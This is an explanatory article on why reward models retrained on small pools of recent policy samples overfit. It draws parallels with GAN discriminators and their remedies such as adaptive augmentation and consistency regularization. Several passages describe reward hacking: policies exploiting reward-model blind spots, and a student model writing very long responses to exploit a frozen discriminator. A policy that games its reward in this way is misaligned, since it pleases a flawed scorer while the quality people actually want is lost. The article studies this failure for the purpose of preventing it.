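# Reward model overfitting to small pools of recent policy samples

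## Why retrain a reward model on recent samples, and what would overfitting mean?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Developers use reward models to train language models on tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer, such as summarizing an article. The language model in training, called the policy, generates responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes responses with high rewards more likely.

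A reward model usually learns to score responses from examples produced by one version of the policy. When the policy changes, developers may retrain the reward model on a batch of the latest outputs. If the batch is small, the reward model may fit its peculiarities instead of anything that makes one response better than another. The discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older method for generating images, has a similar role and overfits when data are scarce.

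### Learning scores from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard recipe, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes its usual sequence of steps. A language model first learns to imitate example responses. It then writes two responses to each prompt, a human annotator picks the better one, and the reward model trains on these pairs.

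Annotators give no numerical grades. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links their choices to scores. It sets the probability that response A beats response B to sigmoid(r(A) - r(B)), where r is the score and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^-z). Training then minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = -log sigmoid(r(better) - r(worse))

Suppose the reward model gives the better response 1.2 and the worse one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the predicted probability of the correct choice is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, the same as guessing.

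The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. It never quite reaches zero, so training keeps pushing apart pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly. For example, widening the gap from 0.8 to 5 cuts the loss from 0.37 to 0.007. On a small set of pairs, any feature that widens the gaps can lower the loss, whether or not it is relevant.

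### Why a fixed reward model becomes unreliable

In the simplest form of RLHF, developers train the reward model once and then freeze it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens next. Human labels are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgment and called it the gold reward model. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimized policies against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, even as the policy went on gaining by the small model's measure. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, their fitted curve for the gold score is

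R = d(α - β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from where it began. The constants α and β depend on factors such as the reward model's size.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the decline to distribution shift. In a toy task with two-dimensional actions, their reward model ranked samples from the starting policy accurately, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy changed. More data from the starting policy would not fix this. When a reward model cannot represent human judgment everywhere, training fits it to the region its data cover, and that fit is generally not the best one for the region the policy moves into.

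The amount of data still limits how far the policy can usefully be optimized. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 to log M. Their analysis assumes that pairs are chosen in advance, without knowing which responses are good. Fresh samples from a partly trained policy break that assumption, which is much of the reason to use them.

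### One round of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the retraining loop in a form that is easy to follow. One round in their experiments went like this:

1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better response in each pair.
3. A much smaller reward model trained on the labeled pairs for five passes, starting from the same initial checkpoint in every round.
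4. The policy trained against the new reward model for 6,000 steps, with a small penalty for drifting from its starting point.

The reward model's sample pool is the set of examples it trains on in step 3. The pool contains fresh samples, drawn from the current policy in step 1, and may also contain older material. Wolf and colleagues tried several mixtures.

In runs that kept all earlier comparisons, the gap between the small reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed over four rounds. The improvement slowed after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. The networks were small by current standards (a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 or 160 million), so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

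Retraining can also reinforce a reward model's errors, according to *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026). The policy generates the data for the next reward model, so it influences its own future scores. In the paper's analysis, a policy that exploits a blind spot in the reward model fills the next pool with low-quality, high-scoring outputs. Experiments with small networks suggest that retraining on these outputs is most likely to reinforce the error when the reward model is too limited to represent the true objective.

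Other methods keep a reward model current with less new data or training. Ackermann and colleagues reweight the original comparisons so that pairs typical of the current policy count for more, which requires no new samples or labels. On a summarization task, this raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%. In a separate single-run test, however, about two thirds of the gain came from a change to the drift penalty made alongside the reweighting. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and trains only a lightweight component in each round.

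### Where the labels come from

Step 2 of the loop can work in several ways, and the choice largely determines what the reward model can learn.

The most direct way to label recent samples is to collect new judgments of their quality from human annotators or, in experiments, from a gold reward model. Human judgments are slow and expensive, which is one reason to keep pools small. When samples are judged in pairs, both responses usually come from the same policy.

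An option that takes less work is to assume that a reference response always beats the policy's own. The reference may come from a human, an expert or a stronger "teacher" model. Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used this rule to train Qwen and Llama models on the text outputs of GPT-5-Chat. For every prompt, the Bradley-Terry loss pushed the score of the teacher's response above the score of the student's, without anyone checking which response was better. *On-Policy Adversarial Flow Distillation for Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) applies the same rule to video and describes the resulting score as a measure of whether the student's videos can still be told apart from the teacher's.

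For some tasks a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, note that such a check can serve as the reward without a reward model. It can also supply labels for training a reward model. In one method they review, a reward model learns from correct and incorrect outcomes to predict whether a prompt wording will lead a language model to the right answer. A learned score is also useful where feedback on intermediate steps would be expensive. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) lists two recent methods, PRIME and iStar, that alternate between updating a reward model for such steps and updating the policy. Automatic checks are cheap and objective, but they don't work for most writing tasks, which have no answer to check.

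### The same loop in GANs and imitation learning

The reference rule comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs). *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) describes training two networks against each other. A generator produces samples, such as images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample came from the real data. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to tell real samples from generated ones and updating the generator to make the discriminator wrong more often. The paper warned that training the discriminator to completion on a finite dataset would cause overfitting.

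Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied the idea to control tasks such as simulated walking, with expert demonstrations in place of real images and a policy in place of the generator. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) summarizes the method as a loop: run the current policy, update the discriminator to separate the policy's behavior from the expert's, then update the policy by reinforcement learning with a reward computed from the discriminator's output. This is the retraining loop above, with the reference rule as the source of labels. Ho and Ermon, too, noted that a very flexible scoring function can easily overfit a finite set of demonstrations.

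Ye and colleagues make this correspondence explicit for language models, with the policy (the student) as the generator and the reward model as the discriminator. When they trained a discriminator on the outputs of a frozen student and then froze the discriminator, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. With continual updates to the discriminator, they saw no such collapse over thousands of steps. That is a good reason to retrain, although avoiding an obvious collapse doesn't show that the reward model has learned what makes a response good.

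### What overfitting means, and what a held-out test misses

A reward model overfits when it does much better on its training pairs than on held-out pairs, which are pairs of the same kind that it never trained on. Gao and colleagues, for example, held out 10% of their 100,000 comparisons. Severe overfitting is easy to recognize from the Bradley-Terry loss because the held-out loss can rise well above 0.69, the loss from guessing. For example, if a reward model has a score gap of 5 on every pair, and ranks all the training pairs correctly but only half of the new ones, its training loss is 0.007 and its held-out loss is about 2.5.

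Overfitting differs from overoptimization, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors, whatever caused them. It also differs from distribution shift, which can make a reward model unreliable even when it has no overfitting gap. To isolate overfitting, the held-out responses should come from the same version of the policy as the training pairs and be labeled the same way. They should also answer different prompts, because a reward model could otherwise recognize a reference response from its training data.

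Even a well-designed held-out test misses some problems. Suppose the pool contains this pair of answers to the question "How many minutes are there in a day?"

- Reference: "There are 1,440 minutes in a day."
- Policy: "Sure! A day has 1,240 minutes."

A reward model could learn to rank the reference higher in at least three ways. It could reward the string "1,440 minutes", which appears only in this training example. This is example memorization. It could penalize "Sure!", which this policy writes at the start of nearly every answer and the reference author never does. "Sure!" is a source feature because it shows who produced the text, regardless of quality. Or the model could reward the correct arithmetic, which is a quality feature. Memorized details and source features are incidental when they have no bearing on quality.

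A held-out question asks how many seconds are in an hour. The reference is again correct, and the policy again writes "Sure!" and gets the number wrong. The last column of the table adds a pair designed to break this pattern, in which "Sure! A week has 168 hours" is correct and "There are 148 hours in a week" is wrong.

| What the score depends on | Training pair | Held-out pair | Pattern-breaking pair |
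|---|---|---|---|
| The string "1,440 minutes" | Correct | Chance | Chance |
| Absence of "Sure!" | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| Correct arithmetic | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The held-out pair exposes memorization, but it cannot distinguish the reward model that penalizes "Sure!" from the one that checks the arithmetic, because the greeting and the error still occur together. The reward model that penalizes "Sure!" has not overfitted in the usual sense, because it has learned a real regularity. Even so, a policy trained against it will learn to drop the greeting and may keep the wrong numbers.

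How likely this is depends on the labels. When both responses come from the same policy, as with fresh judgments or a correctness check on the policy's own answers, they share the same author's habits, so the reward model cannot use those habits to tell them apart. Under the reference rule, it can do so in almost every pair, including pairs in which the policy's answer is just as good.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, give the exact form of this tendency. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible reward model, training on fresh samples under the reference rule leads to the score

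r(x, y) = log[teacher probability of y / policy probability of y] + c(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the response and c(x) is the same for all responses to that prompt. Quality does not appear in the formula. In their example, the teacher gives one type of response 80% of the time and another 20%, while the student does the reverse. The ideal scores of the two types then differ by log 16, or about 2.77. That holds if the first type is correct and the second wrong, and it holds equally if they differ only in their greeting. The rule rewards quality only to the extent that quality is what distinguishes the teacher.

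As the policy approaches the teacher, the ratio approaches one and the ideal scores for a given prompt become equal. The reward model then has no general difference left to learn, so if it still separates the pairs in its pool, it must have memorized them.

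## How do GAN discriminators overfit, and what prevents it?

A GAN discriminator trains on real and generated images. The generator can produce new images without limit, but the real ones come from a fixed dataset, and the discriminator trains on each of them many times. If the dataset is small, the discriminator can learn to recognize the individual images in it.

A reward model that trains on a few reference responses under the reference rule is in a similar position. But a discriminator gets new generated images at every step, while the reward model may have only a small batch of policy responses, so it could memorize those as well as the reference responses.

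### Training with too few images

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) showed how this happens in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, the study that most later work builds on. They trained StyleGAN2, a leading image GAN at the time, on random subsets of FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs. They tracked the quality of the generated images during training.

Their measure of quality was the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To compute it, researchers run real and generated images through Inception, an existing image classification network, which turns each image into a list of numerical features. FID then compares the mean μ and the covariance matrix C of the features in the two sets:

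FID = |μ_real - μ_gen|² + trace(C_real + C_gen - 2(C_real C_gen)^(1/2))

A lower FID is better, because the score rises when generated images look unrealistic or lack variety. Karras and colleagues always compared 50,000 generated images with the full set of real images, including those they had left out of training.

In every run, FID fell at first and then began to rise, and the rise started sooner with less data. In *Deceive D* (Jiang, Dai and colleagues, 2021), StyleGAN2 reached an FID of 3.9 when trained on all 70,000 faces, 27.7 with 7,000, 37.8 with 5,000 and 86.4 with 1,000.

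The rise and fall in quality resembles the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues found with a frozen reward model. But here quality declined even though the GAN discriminator trained on fresh samples throughout. Frequent retraining on fresh samples therefore doesn't prevent the decline if there are too few reference examples.

Karras and colleagues traced the decline to the discriminator's scores, which are positive for images it classifies as real and negative for those it classifies as generated. Early in training, the scores of real and generated images overlapped. The two sets of scores then drifted apart, and FID began to worsen at about the time they stopped overlapping.

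Drifting scores alone don't prove overfitting, because a discriminator that was improving would also separate real images from generated ones. The stronger evidence was that, as training continued, the discriminator scored real photographs outside its training set more and more like generated images. It was recognizing its training photographs and treating other real faces as fakes.

Overfitting also damaged the feedback to the generator. A generator learns from the gradient of the discriminator's score, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the score. In runs without any remedy, these gradients became very simple over time because the discriminator came to rely on a handful of features. A generator that got those features right could produce nonsense elsewhere in the image without lowering its score.

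### Augmentation and leaking

The usual remedy for overfitting in image classifiers is augmentation. During training, the classifier sees flipped, shifted or recolored copies of its images, which makes individual images harder to memorize. In a GAN, augmenting the real images can cause a problem called leaking, in which the generator learns to imitate the augmented copies. Adding noise to the training photographs, for example, results in a generator that produces noisy photographs.

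Karras and colleagues avoided most leaking by altering every image the discriminator sees, real or generated, during both discriminator and generator updates. Another group developed a similar method, DiffAugment, at about the same time. That group also tested partial versions, according to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025). Altering only the real images caused leaking. Altering both real and generated images, but only while updating the discriminator, upset the balance between the networks and gave even worse results.

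Treating real and generated images alike isn't always enough, as rotation illustrates. Suppose that all the real photographs are upright. With probability p, training rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, choosing each angle equally often. Otherwise it leaves the image alone. The share of real images that reach the discriminator upright is then

1 - 3p/4

Now suppose that the generator makes only a fraction q of its images upright. After the random rotations, the upright share of its images is

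q(1 - p) + p/4

The difference between the two shares is (1 - p)(1 - q). If p is 1, the difference is zero for every q, and both sources give the discriminator equal numbers of images in each orientation. The generator then has no reason to produce upright faces. If p is below 1, the difference is zero only when q is 1, so the generator can match the real data only by making every face upright.

The size of the difference matters too, because a small difference is hard to learn from a limited number of images. For a generator that gets half its images upright, the difference is 25 percentage points when p is 0.5, 10 points when p is 0.8 and only 2.5 points when p is 0.95. In the experiments, generators always produced upright faces when p was below about 0.85. When p was close to 1, they ended up with a random orientation. At values in between, some runs began with the wrong orientation and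 partly corrected it. Karras and colleagues concluded that leaks are unlikely in practice if p stays below 0.8.

They also proved a more general result. If x is the distribution of generated images, y is the distribution of real ones, and T is the effect of random alteration on a distribution, then training pushes Tx to equal Ty. When T is invertible, Tx can equal Ty only if x equals y, so the alterations don't leak into the generated images.

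The effect on the whole distribution has to be invertible, even if individual images cannot be recovered. Blacking out 90% of images is safe by this test, because the remaining 10% still show what the originals look like. For rotations, T is invertible if the Fourier transform of the probabilities of the four angles contains no zeros. In the example above, the transform's values are 1, 1 - p, 1 - p and 1 - p, so the condition fails only when p is 1. The theorem guarantees that the correct distribution is the only exact solution, but not that training will find it, which is why the practical limit on p is lower than 1.

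The full method used 18 alterations in six groups, and they helped less as the amount of training data grew. With 2,000 training images, strong augmentation worked best. Most of the benefit came from flips, shifts, rotations and other geometric changes, while color changes helped modestly. Filtering, adding noise and blanking out a rectangle (cutout) did little. With 10,000 images, strong augmentation was less useful. With 140,000 (the 70,000 faces and their mirror images), every group made the results worse.

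### Adjusting the strength during training

Since the best strength depends on how much the discriminator is overfitting, Karras and colleagues designed a procedure to measure overfitting and adjust p automatically. They called it adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA) and considered two measures:

r_v = (E[D_train] - E[D_validation]) / (E[D_train] - E[D_generated])

r_t = E[sign(D_train)]

D_train, D_validation and D_generated are the discriminator's scores for training images, held-out real images and generated images. E is an average over four minibatches, or 256 images. Both measures are near 0 when there is no overfitting and reach 1 when overfitting is complete.

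The first measure, r_v, shows where the average score of held-out images falls between the averages for training and generated images. If training images average 2 and generated images average -2, a held-out average of 1 gives an r_v of 0.25. A held-out average of -1, which is closer to the generated images, gives 0.75.

The second measure, r_t, uses only the sign of each training image's score. It is 0 when half the training images have positive scores and 1 when all of them do. ADA aims for 0.6, which means that 80% of the training images score above zero. The procedure is short:

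1. Set p to 0.
2. Train on four minibatches. Apply each type of alteration to each image with probability p.
3. Calculate r_t from the scores of the training images.
4. If r_t is above 0.6, raise p by a small fixed step. If it is below 0.6, lower p by the same step, but never below 0.
5. Return to step 2.

The step is large enough for p to rise from 0 to 1 over 500,000 images. Karras and colleagues preferred r_t because it requires no held-out images, which are hard to spare when data are scarce. But r_t measures overfitting only indirectly, since it also rises when the generator is poor and the discriminator separates the images by real differences. This ambiguity would matter even more if the measures were adapted to reward models, because a weak policy's responses may in fact be worse than the references.

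In the face experiments, adjusting p by either measure gave better results than the best fixed p. A fixed value tended to be too strong at the start of training and too weak at the end. With ADA, the scores of real and generated images continued to overlap, and the gradients reaching the generator stayed detailed.

With only 2,000 images, the alterations available to ADA weren't powerful enough to make up for the lack of data. ADA raised p almost to 1 by the end of training, well past the safe limit for leaks, and FID had already begun to worsen when p passed about 0.5.

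ADA also improved results on datasets that were small to begin with. On 1,336 portraits from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, FID fell from 57.3 to 18.2. On 1,944 overlapping crops from 162 images of breast cancer tissue, it fell from 97.7 to 15.7. On 4,738 wild animal faces, it fell much less, from 3.5 to 3.1.

However, FID is unreliable for very small datasets. Karras and colleagues calculated the FID of a hypothetical generator that only copies its training images. With 1,000 faces, ADA scored no better than this copier, so FID no longer distinguished a good generator from one that memorizes. They also reported the kernel inception distance (KID) for this reason, which compares the same kind of features without the bias that small samples cause in FID. On the museum portraits, KID (multiplied by 1,000) fell from 35.7 to 2.4.

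Starting from a GAN already trained on FFHQ also helped. The best KID in each run on the portraits was then 3.2 without ADA and 0.8 with it. In similar experiments on small sets of faces, pretrained networks quickly reached reasonable quality, then deteriorated as training continued unless ADA was on. Reward models usually start from pretrained language models, so they may also improve early and then overfit.

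Making the discriminator smaller did not prevent overfitting and generally hurt quality. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, was much less effective than ADA, even when the same procedure controlled the strength of both.

### Consistency regularization

Augmentation gives an image and its altered copy the same label. Consistency regularization goes further and penalizes the discriminator for giving them different scores. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Consistency Regularization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, added this penalty to the discriminator's loss:

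loss = L_D + λ |D(x) - D(T(x))|²

L_D is the ordinary discriminator loss, x is a real image, T(x) is an altered copy of x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The standard alteration shifted the image by a few pixels and sometimes flipped it horizontally. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten categories, the penalty lowered the FID of a small GAN from 24.7 to 18.7.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the penalty works by reducing overfitting. They trained one GAN with no remedy, one with augmentation alone and one with the consistency penalty. Augmentation alone made the discriminator much more accurate on held-out images, but FID barely changed. With the consistency penalty, held-out accuracy was the same as with augmentation alone, but FID was much lower. They attribute this to the discriminator learning more meaningful features, because the penalty makes it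 treat images with the same content alike.

In the run with augmentation alone, the discriminator did well on a held-out test but still gave the generator poor feedback. However, Zhang and colleagues seem to have altered only the real images in that run. The generator may then have learned to make shifted images, which would have cancelled some of the benefit of augmentation.

Their consistency penalty also leaks augmentations into generated images, because it too applies only to real images. Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Improved Consistency Regularization for GANs* using cutout, whose black rectangles are easy to spot. They inspected 600 generated images for each setting, and with the largest rectangles, 66% contained visible traces of cutout.

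Their solution, balanced consistency regularization (bCR), adds a second penalty for generated images:

loss = L_D + λ_real |D(x) - D(T(x))|² + λ_fake |D(G(z)) - D(T(G(z)))|²

Here z is the random input that the generator G turns into an image. With both penalties at equal strength, the share of images with cutout traces fell from 66% to 1%.

Zhao and colleagues also introduced latent consistency regularization (zCR), which changes the random input z instead of the finished image. They add a little noise to z, generate a second image, and penalize the discriminator if its scores for the two images differ. On its own, this would encourage the generator to produce the same image for every input, so they also reward the generator for making the two images different.

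The following table gives their FID results for BigGAN, a large GAN that generates images of a chosen category. CR is the original penalty on real images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 14.73 | 8.73 |
| BigGAN with CR | 11.48 | 6.66 |
| BigGAN with bCR | 10.54 | 6.24 |
| BigGAN with zCR | 10.19 | 5.87 |
| BigGAN with bCR and zCR | 9.21 | 5.38 |

These runs used the full datasets, so they show that consistency regularization helps in general but are weaker evidence about severe data shortages. The evidence for regularizing generated images is also more mixed than it appears in the table. When Zhang and colleagues tried it in their earlier work, FID on CIFAR-10 improved from 20.2 to 15.5 for a small GAN but worsened from 11.5 to 12.5 for BigGAN.

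Karras and colleagues were the first to test bCR on small datasets. It was highly effective when data was moderately scarce, but the alterations leaked into the generated images. When they used shifts, the generator began to produce shifted faces. The average image of 10,000 generated faces was visibly blurred, while the average for ADA matched that of the real photographs. Rotations of up to 45 degrees leaked in the same way.

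This result probably differs from the cutout experiment because the two penalties create different incentives. When only real images have altered copies, the discriminator can learn that black rectangles are a sign of a real image, and the generator gains by drawing them. Under bCR, rectangles occur in both real and generated images, so they don't help the discriminator tell the two apart. Because the generator neither gains nor loses by reproducing an alteration, it may drift into shifting its images, which takes no special effort, without ever drawing black rectangles. Zhao and colleagues cautioned that leaks are much harder to confirm when the alteration is less visible.

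By contrast, if generated faces were off-center more often than real ones, a discriminator trained with ADA could still detect the difference after augmentation and penalize it, because ADA does not train it to ignore shifts.

Learning to ignore an alteration could be an advantage for a reward model, because it is supposed to measure quality. A GAN has to match its training data in every respect, so if its discriminator ignores shifts, the generator can produce shifted images, which are errors. If adding or removing "Sure!" doesn't change a reward model's score, the policy can keep its greeting without lowering its score and has to improve something else to raise it. This works only if the alteration doesn't affect quality, which is harder to ensure for text than for a photograph shifted by a few pixels.

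Karras and colleagues also combined the two methods by augmenting each image with ADA and then applying bCR to the result. The gains were largely additive, which suggests the methods address partly different problems.

### Presenting generated images as real

Jiang and colleagues introduced adaptive pseudo augmentation (APA), which labels some generated images as real instead of altering the images. With probability p, the discriminator receives one of these mislabeled images in place of a real one. APA adjusts p in nearly the same way as ADA, usually with the same target of 0.6 for r_t.

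The mislabeled images limit how certain the discriminator can be. If a fraction α of the images labeled real are in fact generated, the ideal discriminator assigns an image that only the generator would produce a probability of α/(1 + α) of being real, not 0. If α is 0.5, that probability is one third. Jiang and colleagues proved that the generator's best strategy is still to match the real data exactly.

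Their comparison with ADA used StyleGAN2 on a set of 5,153 cat faces and on FFHQ. The figures are FIDs.

| Method | Cats | 5,000 human faces | 70,000 human faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.74 | 37.83 | 3.86 |
| ADA | 6.05 | 11.41 | 4.02 |
| APA | 4.88 | 13.25 | 3.68 |
| ADA and APA | 4.38 | 8.38 | 3.81 |

APA prevented most of the damage on 5,000 faces without altering any images, so much of the problem seems to come from the discriminator's overconfidence on its training examples. But one-sided label smoothing, a mild correction that lowers the target for real images from 1 to 0.9, reduced FID only to 34.0. The table also confirms that ADA can slightly worsen results when data are plentiful.

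### Can a discriminator memorize and still teach?

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan were less concerned about memorization in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced BigGAN. They trained it on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Their discriminators classified more than 98% of the training images correctly but only 50% to 55% of held-out images, about the same as guessing.

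This is severe overfitting by the usual standard, yet BigGAN lowered the best FID on ImageNet from 18.65 to 7.4, and its images were visibly different from the closest photographs in the training set. Brock and colleagues argued that a discriminator's role is to distill the training data and give the generator a useful signal, so it does not need to generalize.

Their attempts to restrain the discriminator partly support this view. Both dropout and a smaller discriminator made the results worse. A penalty on steep changes in the score around real images made training stable, but at its standard strength it reduced the Inception Score, another measure of image quality and variety, by 45%. However, none of the restraints they tested raised held-out accuracy above chance, so these experiments don't show what preventing memorization would have done.

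Brock and colleagues also suspected that fitting the training photographs too well caused the spikes they observed in the discriminator's weights. Once a discriminator classifies every training photograph correctly and by a wide margin, only the generated images contribute to its updates, and these updates push all scores down. Eventually the discriminator may misclassify many real images at once and undergo a large, sudden correction. The researchers could not confirm this explanation, and changing the loss so that more real images contributed to the updates did not remove the spikes.

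BigGAN's training on ImageNet eventually collapsed, and the published results come from checkpoints saved before the collapse. Training stayed stable for far longer on a much larger dataset of 292 million images.

The difference in data may explain why Brock et al. and Karras et al. reached such different conclusions. A discriminator probably has to learn a great deal about what photographs look like to memorize 1.2 million varied ones, but it can memorize 2,000 faces by relying on a few accidental details. This would also fit Karras et al.'s finding that feedback on small datasets shrinks to a handful of features. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

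A generator may be able to learn from a discriminator that has memorized its training data, but this applies only partly to reward models. A generator receives a gradient for every pixel, so it can benefit from the direction of a change even when the score is unreliable. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a language policy receives only the scores of its own responses, so it has nothing else to learn from if the reward model cannot rank new responses.

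### Where the methods stand

A 2025 survey by De Mitri and colleagues reports that several groups independently concluded that augmentation should be applied to both real and generated images when updating the discriminator and the generator. The survey also describes a systematic comparison of augmentations in GANs that used bCR. Shifting the image and zooming out helped substantially, but adding noise did not. The best result, a record on CIFAR-10 at the time, came from combining the most effective augmentation with bCR and a contrastive loss, which trains the discriminator to recognize two altered copies of the same image.

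With fewer than about 100 images, GANs trained from scratch still overfit severely and produce little variety, even with adaptive augmentation. Research on such small datasets has moved toward other solutions, such as giving the discriminator an additional task. In a lightweight GAN that the survey describes, small decoder networks reconstruct each image from the discriminator's internal features. This forces the discriminator to represent the whole image rather than only a few details.

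The other common solution is to adapt a GAN already trained on a large dataset. This brings back a trade-off between quality and variety. In tests that the survey reviews, some adapted GANs kept the variety of their original images but produced less convincing examples of the new kind, while others produced convincing images with far less variety.

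## How few samples are too few for a reward model?

A reward model can have too few labels, reference responses or fresh samples, depending on how developers label its pool and how often they update it, whereas a GAN can only have too few real images.

### Which side is scarce?

When people judge the policy's responses, labels are scarcer than responses. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, relied on about 40 contractors and a reward model dataset of 33,000 prompts, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

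The reference rule labels samples without human annotation, and the references come from a fixed collection that training reuses. Fresh samples take only computing time, but the policy has to generate new ones after every update, so each batch is small.

| Study | Source of labels | New pairs | How the reward model uses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | Gold reward model | 1,000 per round | Five passes, restarting from the initial checkpoint |
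| Ye and colleagues | Reference rule | 2,048 per update (256 prompts, 8 responses each) | One update, continuing from the previous one |
| Ma and colleagues, without older samples | Reference rule | 256 per update | One update, continuing from the previous one |

The references in the last two studies are not scarce by GAN standards. Ma and colleagues had 192,014 teacher responses, more than twice the number of photographs in FFHQ. Ye and colleagues had about 200,000 and trained their discriminator on them for only three passes, with new student responses each time.

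A batch of 256 is also less limiting than it looks, because the discriminator keeps what it learned from earlier batches. Wolf and colleagues restarted their reward models in every round, so in the runs that discarded older comparisons, the models trained on only 1,000 pairs. The risk of memorization therefore depends on how many different examples the reward model has trained on since its last restart and how often it has trained on each one. However, only the latest batches contain information about the current policy.

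Developers have a reason to accept small pools. Gao and colleagues extended their formula for the gold score to k rounds of retraining, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round:

R = d(α - β log d + β log k)

Suppose a developer can afford 8,000 labels. Using 16 rounds instead of 4 would raise the gold score by βd log 4, or about 1.39βd, according to this formula. But each round's new pool would shrink from 2,000 pairs to 500, which would probably make α and β worse. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail when rounds become too short, but they didn't determine how short is too short.

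### How many labels can a scoring layer fit?

A reward model usually ends in a linear scoring layer. The network turns a prompt and response into a list of d features, and the layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. For language models with about 8 billion parameters, d is often 4,096.

If v is the better response's feature vector minus the worse one's, and w is the layer's weight vector, the layer ranks the pair correctly when w · v is positive. Swapping the label reverses the sign of v. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, therefore describes reward model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

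Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how many labelings such a layer can fit. N pairs have 2^N possible labelings. If the difference vectors are in general position, which means that any d of them are linearly independent, the number the layer can fit is

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N-1 choose 0) + (N-1 choose 1) + ... + (N-1 choose d-1)]

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one example at a time. For pairs, it works as follows. Take any labeling that the layer can fit and add a new pair. If some suitable weights score the new pair as an exact tie, a tiny adjustment can turn the tie either way, so both labels are possible. Otherwise, only one is. Requiring a tie uses up one dimension, so C(N, d-1) labelings allow it, and

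C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d-1)

With two features, for example, the layer can fit all 4 labelings of two pairs, 6 of the 8 labelings of three pairs, and 8 of the 16 labelings of four. Cover and Efron state the theorem for sets of inequalities like w · v > 0, so it applies directly to pairs.

With 4,096 features, the scoring layer can fit any labels, even random ones, on 4,096 pairs. It can fit about 98% of possible labelings at 8,000 pairs, exactly half at 8,192, and about 1% at 8,400. A model of this size could therefore fit any labels on any pool in the table above by training only the scoring layer.

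A layer that fits the training pairs may still predict new ones poorly. Cover called a new example ambiguous if two sets of weights can fit all the training labels but classify it differently. Averaged over all the labelings that the layer can fit, the share of new examples that are ambiguous is C(N, d-1)/C(N, d). With 4,096 features, that share is almost 100% after 4,096 pairs, 98% after 8,192 and about a third after 16,384. Cover noted that this analysis ignores how real examples tend to cluster by category and how training algorithms tend to place the boundary midway between categories. Both tendencies should make new examples easier to classify.

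Comparisons of several responses to one prompt are not in general position. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, but only eight of their difference vectors are independent, because A - C is the sum of A - B and B - C. In separate work on rankings, Cover showed that n - 1 features can produce any ordering of n points. Eight features can therefore fit any ranking of nine responses, so the 36 pairs constrain a reward model much less than 36 unrelated pairs would.

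### When does an accidental feature look useful?

A reward model can also be misled by a single feature that happens to match the labels, such as the presence of a semicolon. Suppose that there are m yes/no features, that each one predicts the winner of all n pairs, and that none has any real connection to the labels. The accuracy of each feature then averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). The largest of m draws from a normal distribution is typically no more than √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average, so the best feature reaches an accuracy of up to about

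0.5 + √(ln m / 2n)

Aouad and colleagues used the same kind of bound to limit how much a policy can really gain from M comparisons. Here it limits how good a useless feature can look. With 10,000 features, the results are:

| Pairs | Best accidental accuracy |
|---|---|
| 64 | 0.77 |
| 256 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 |
| 4,096 | 0.53 |

The number of features matters much less than the number of pairs. With a million features, the figure for 256 pairs rises only from 0.63 to 0.66.

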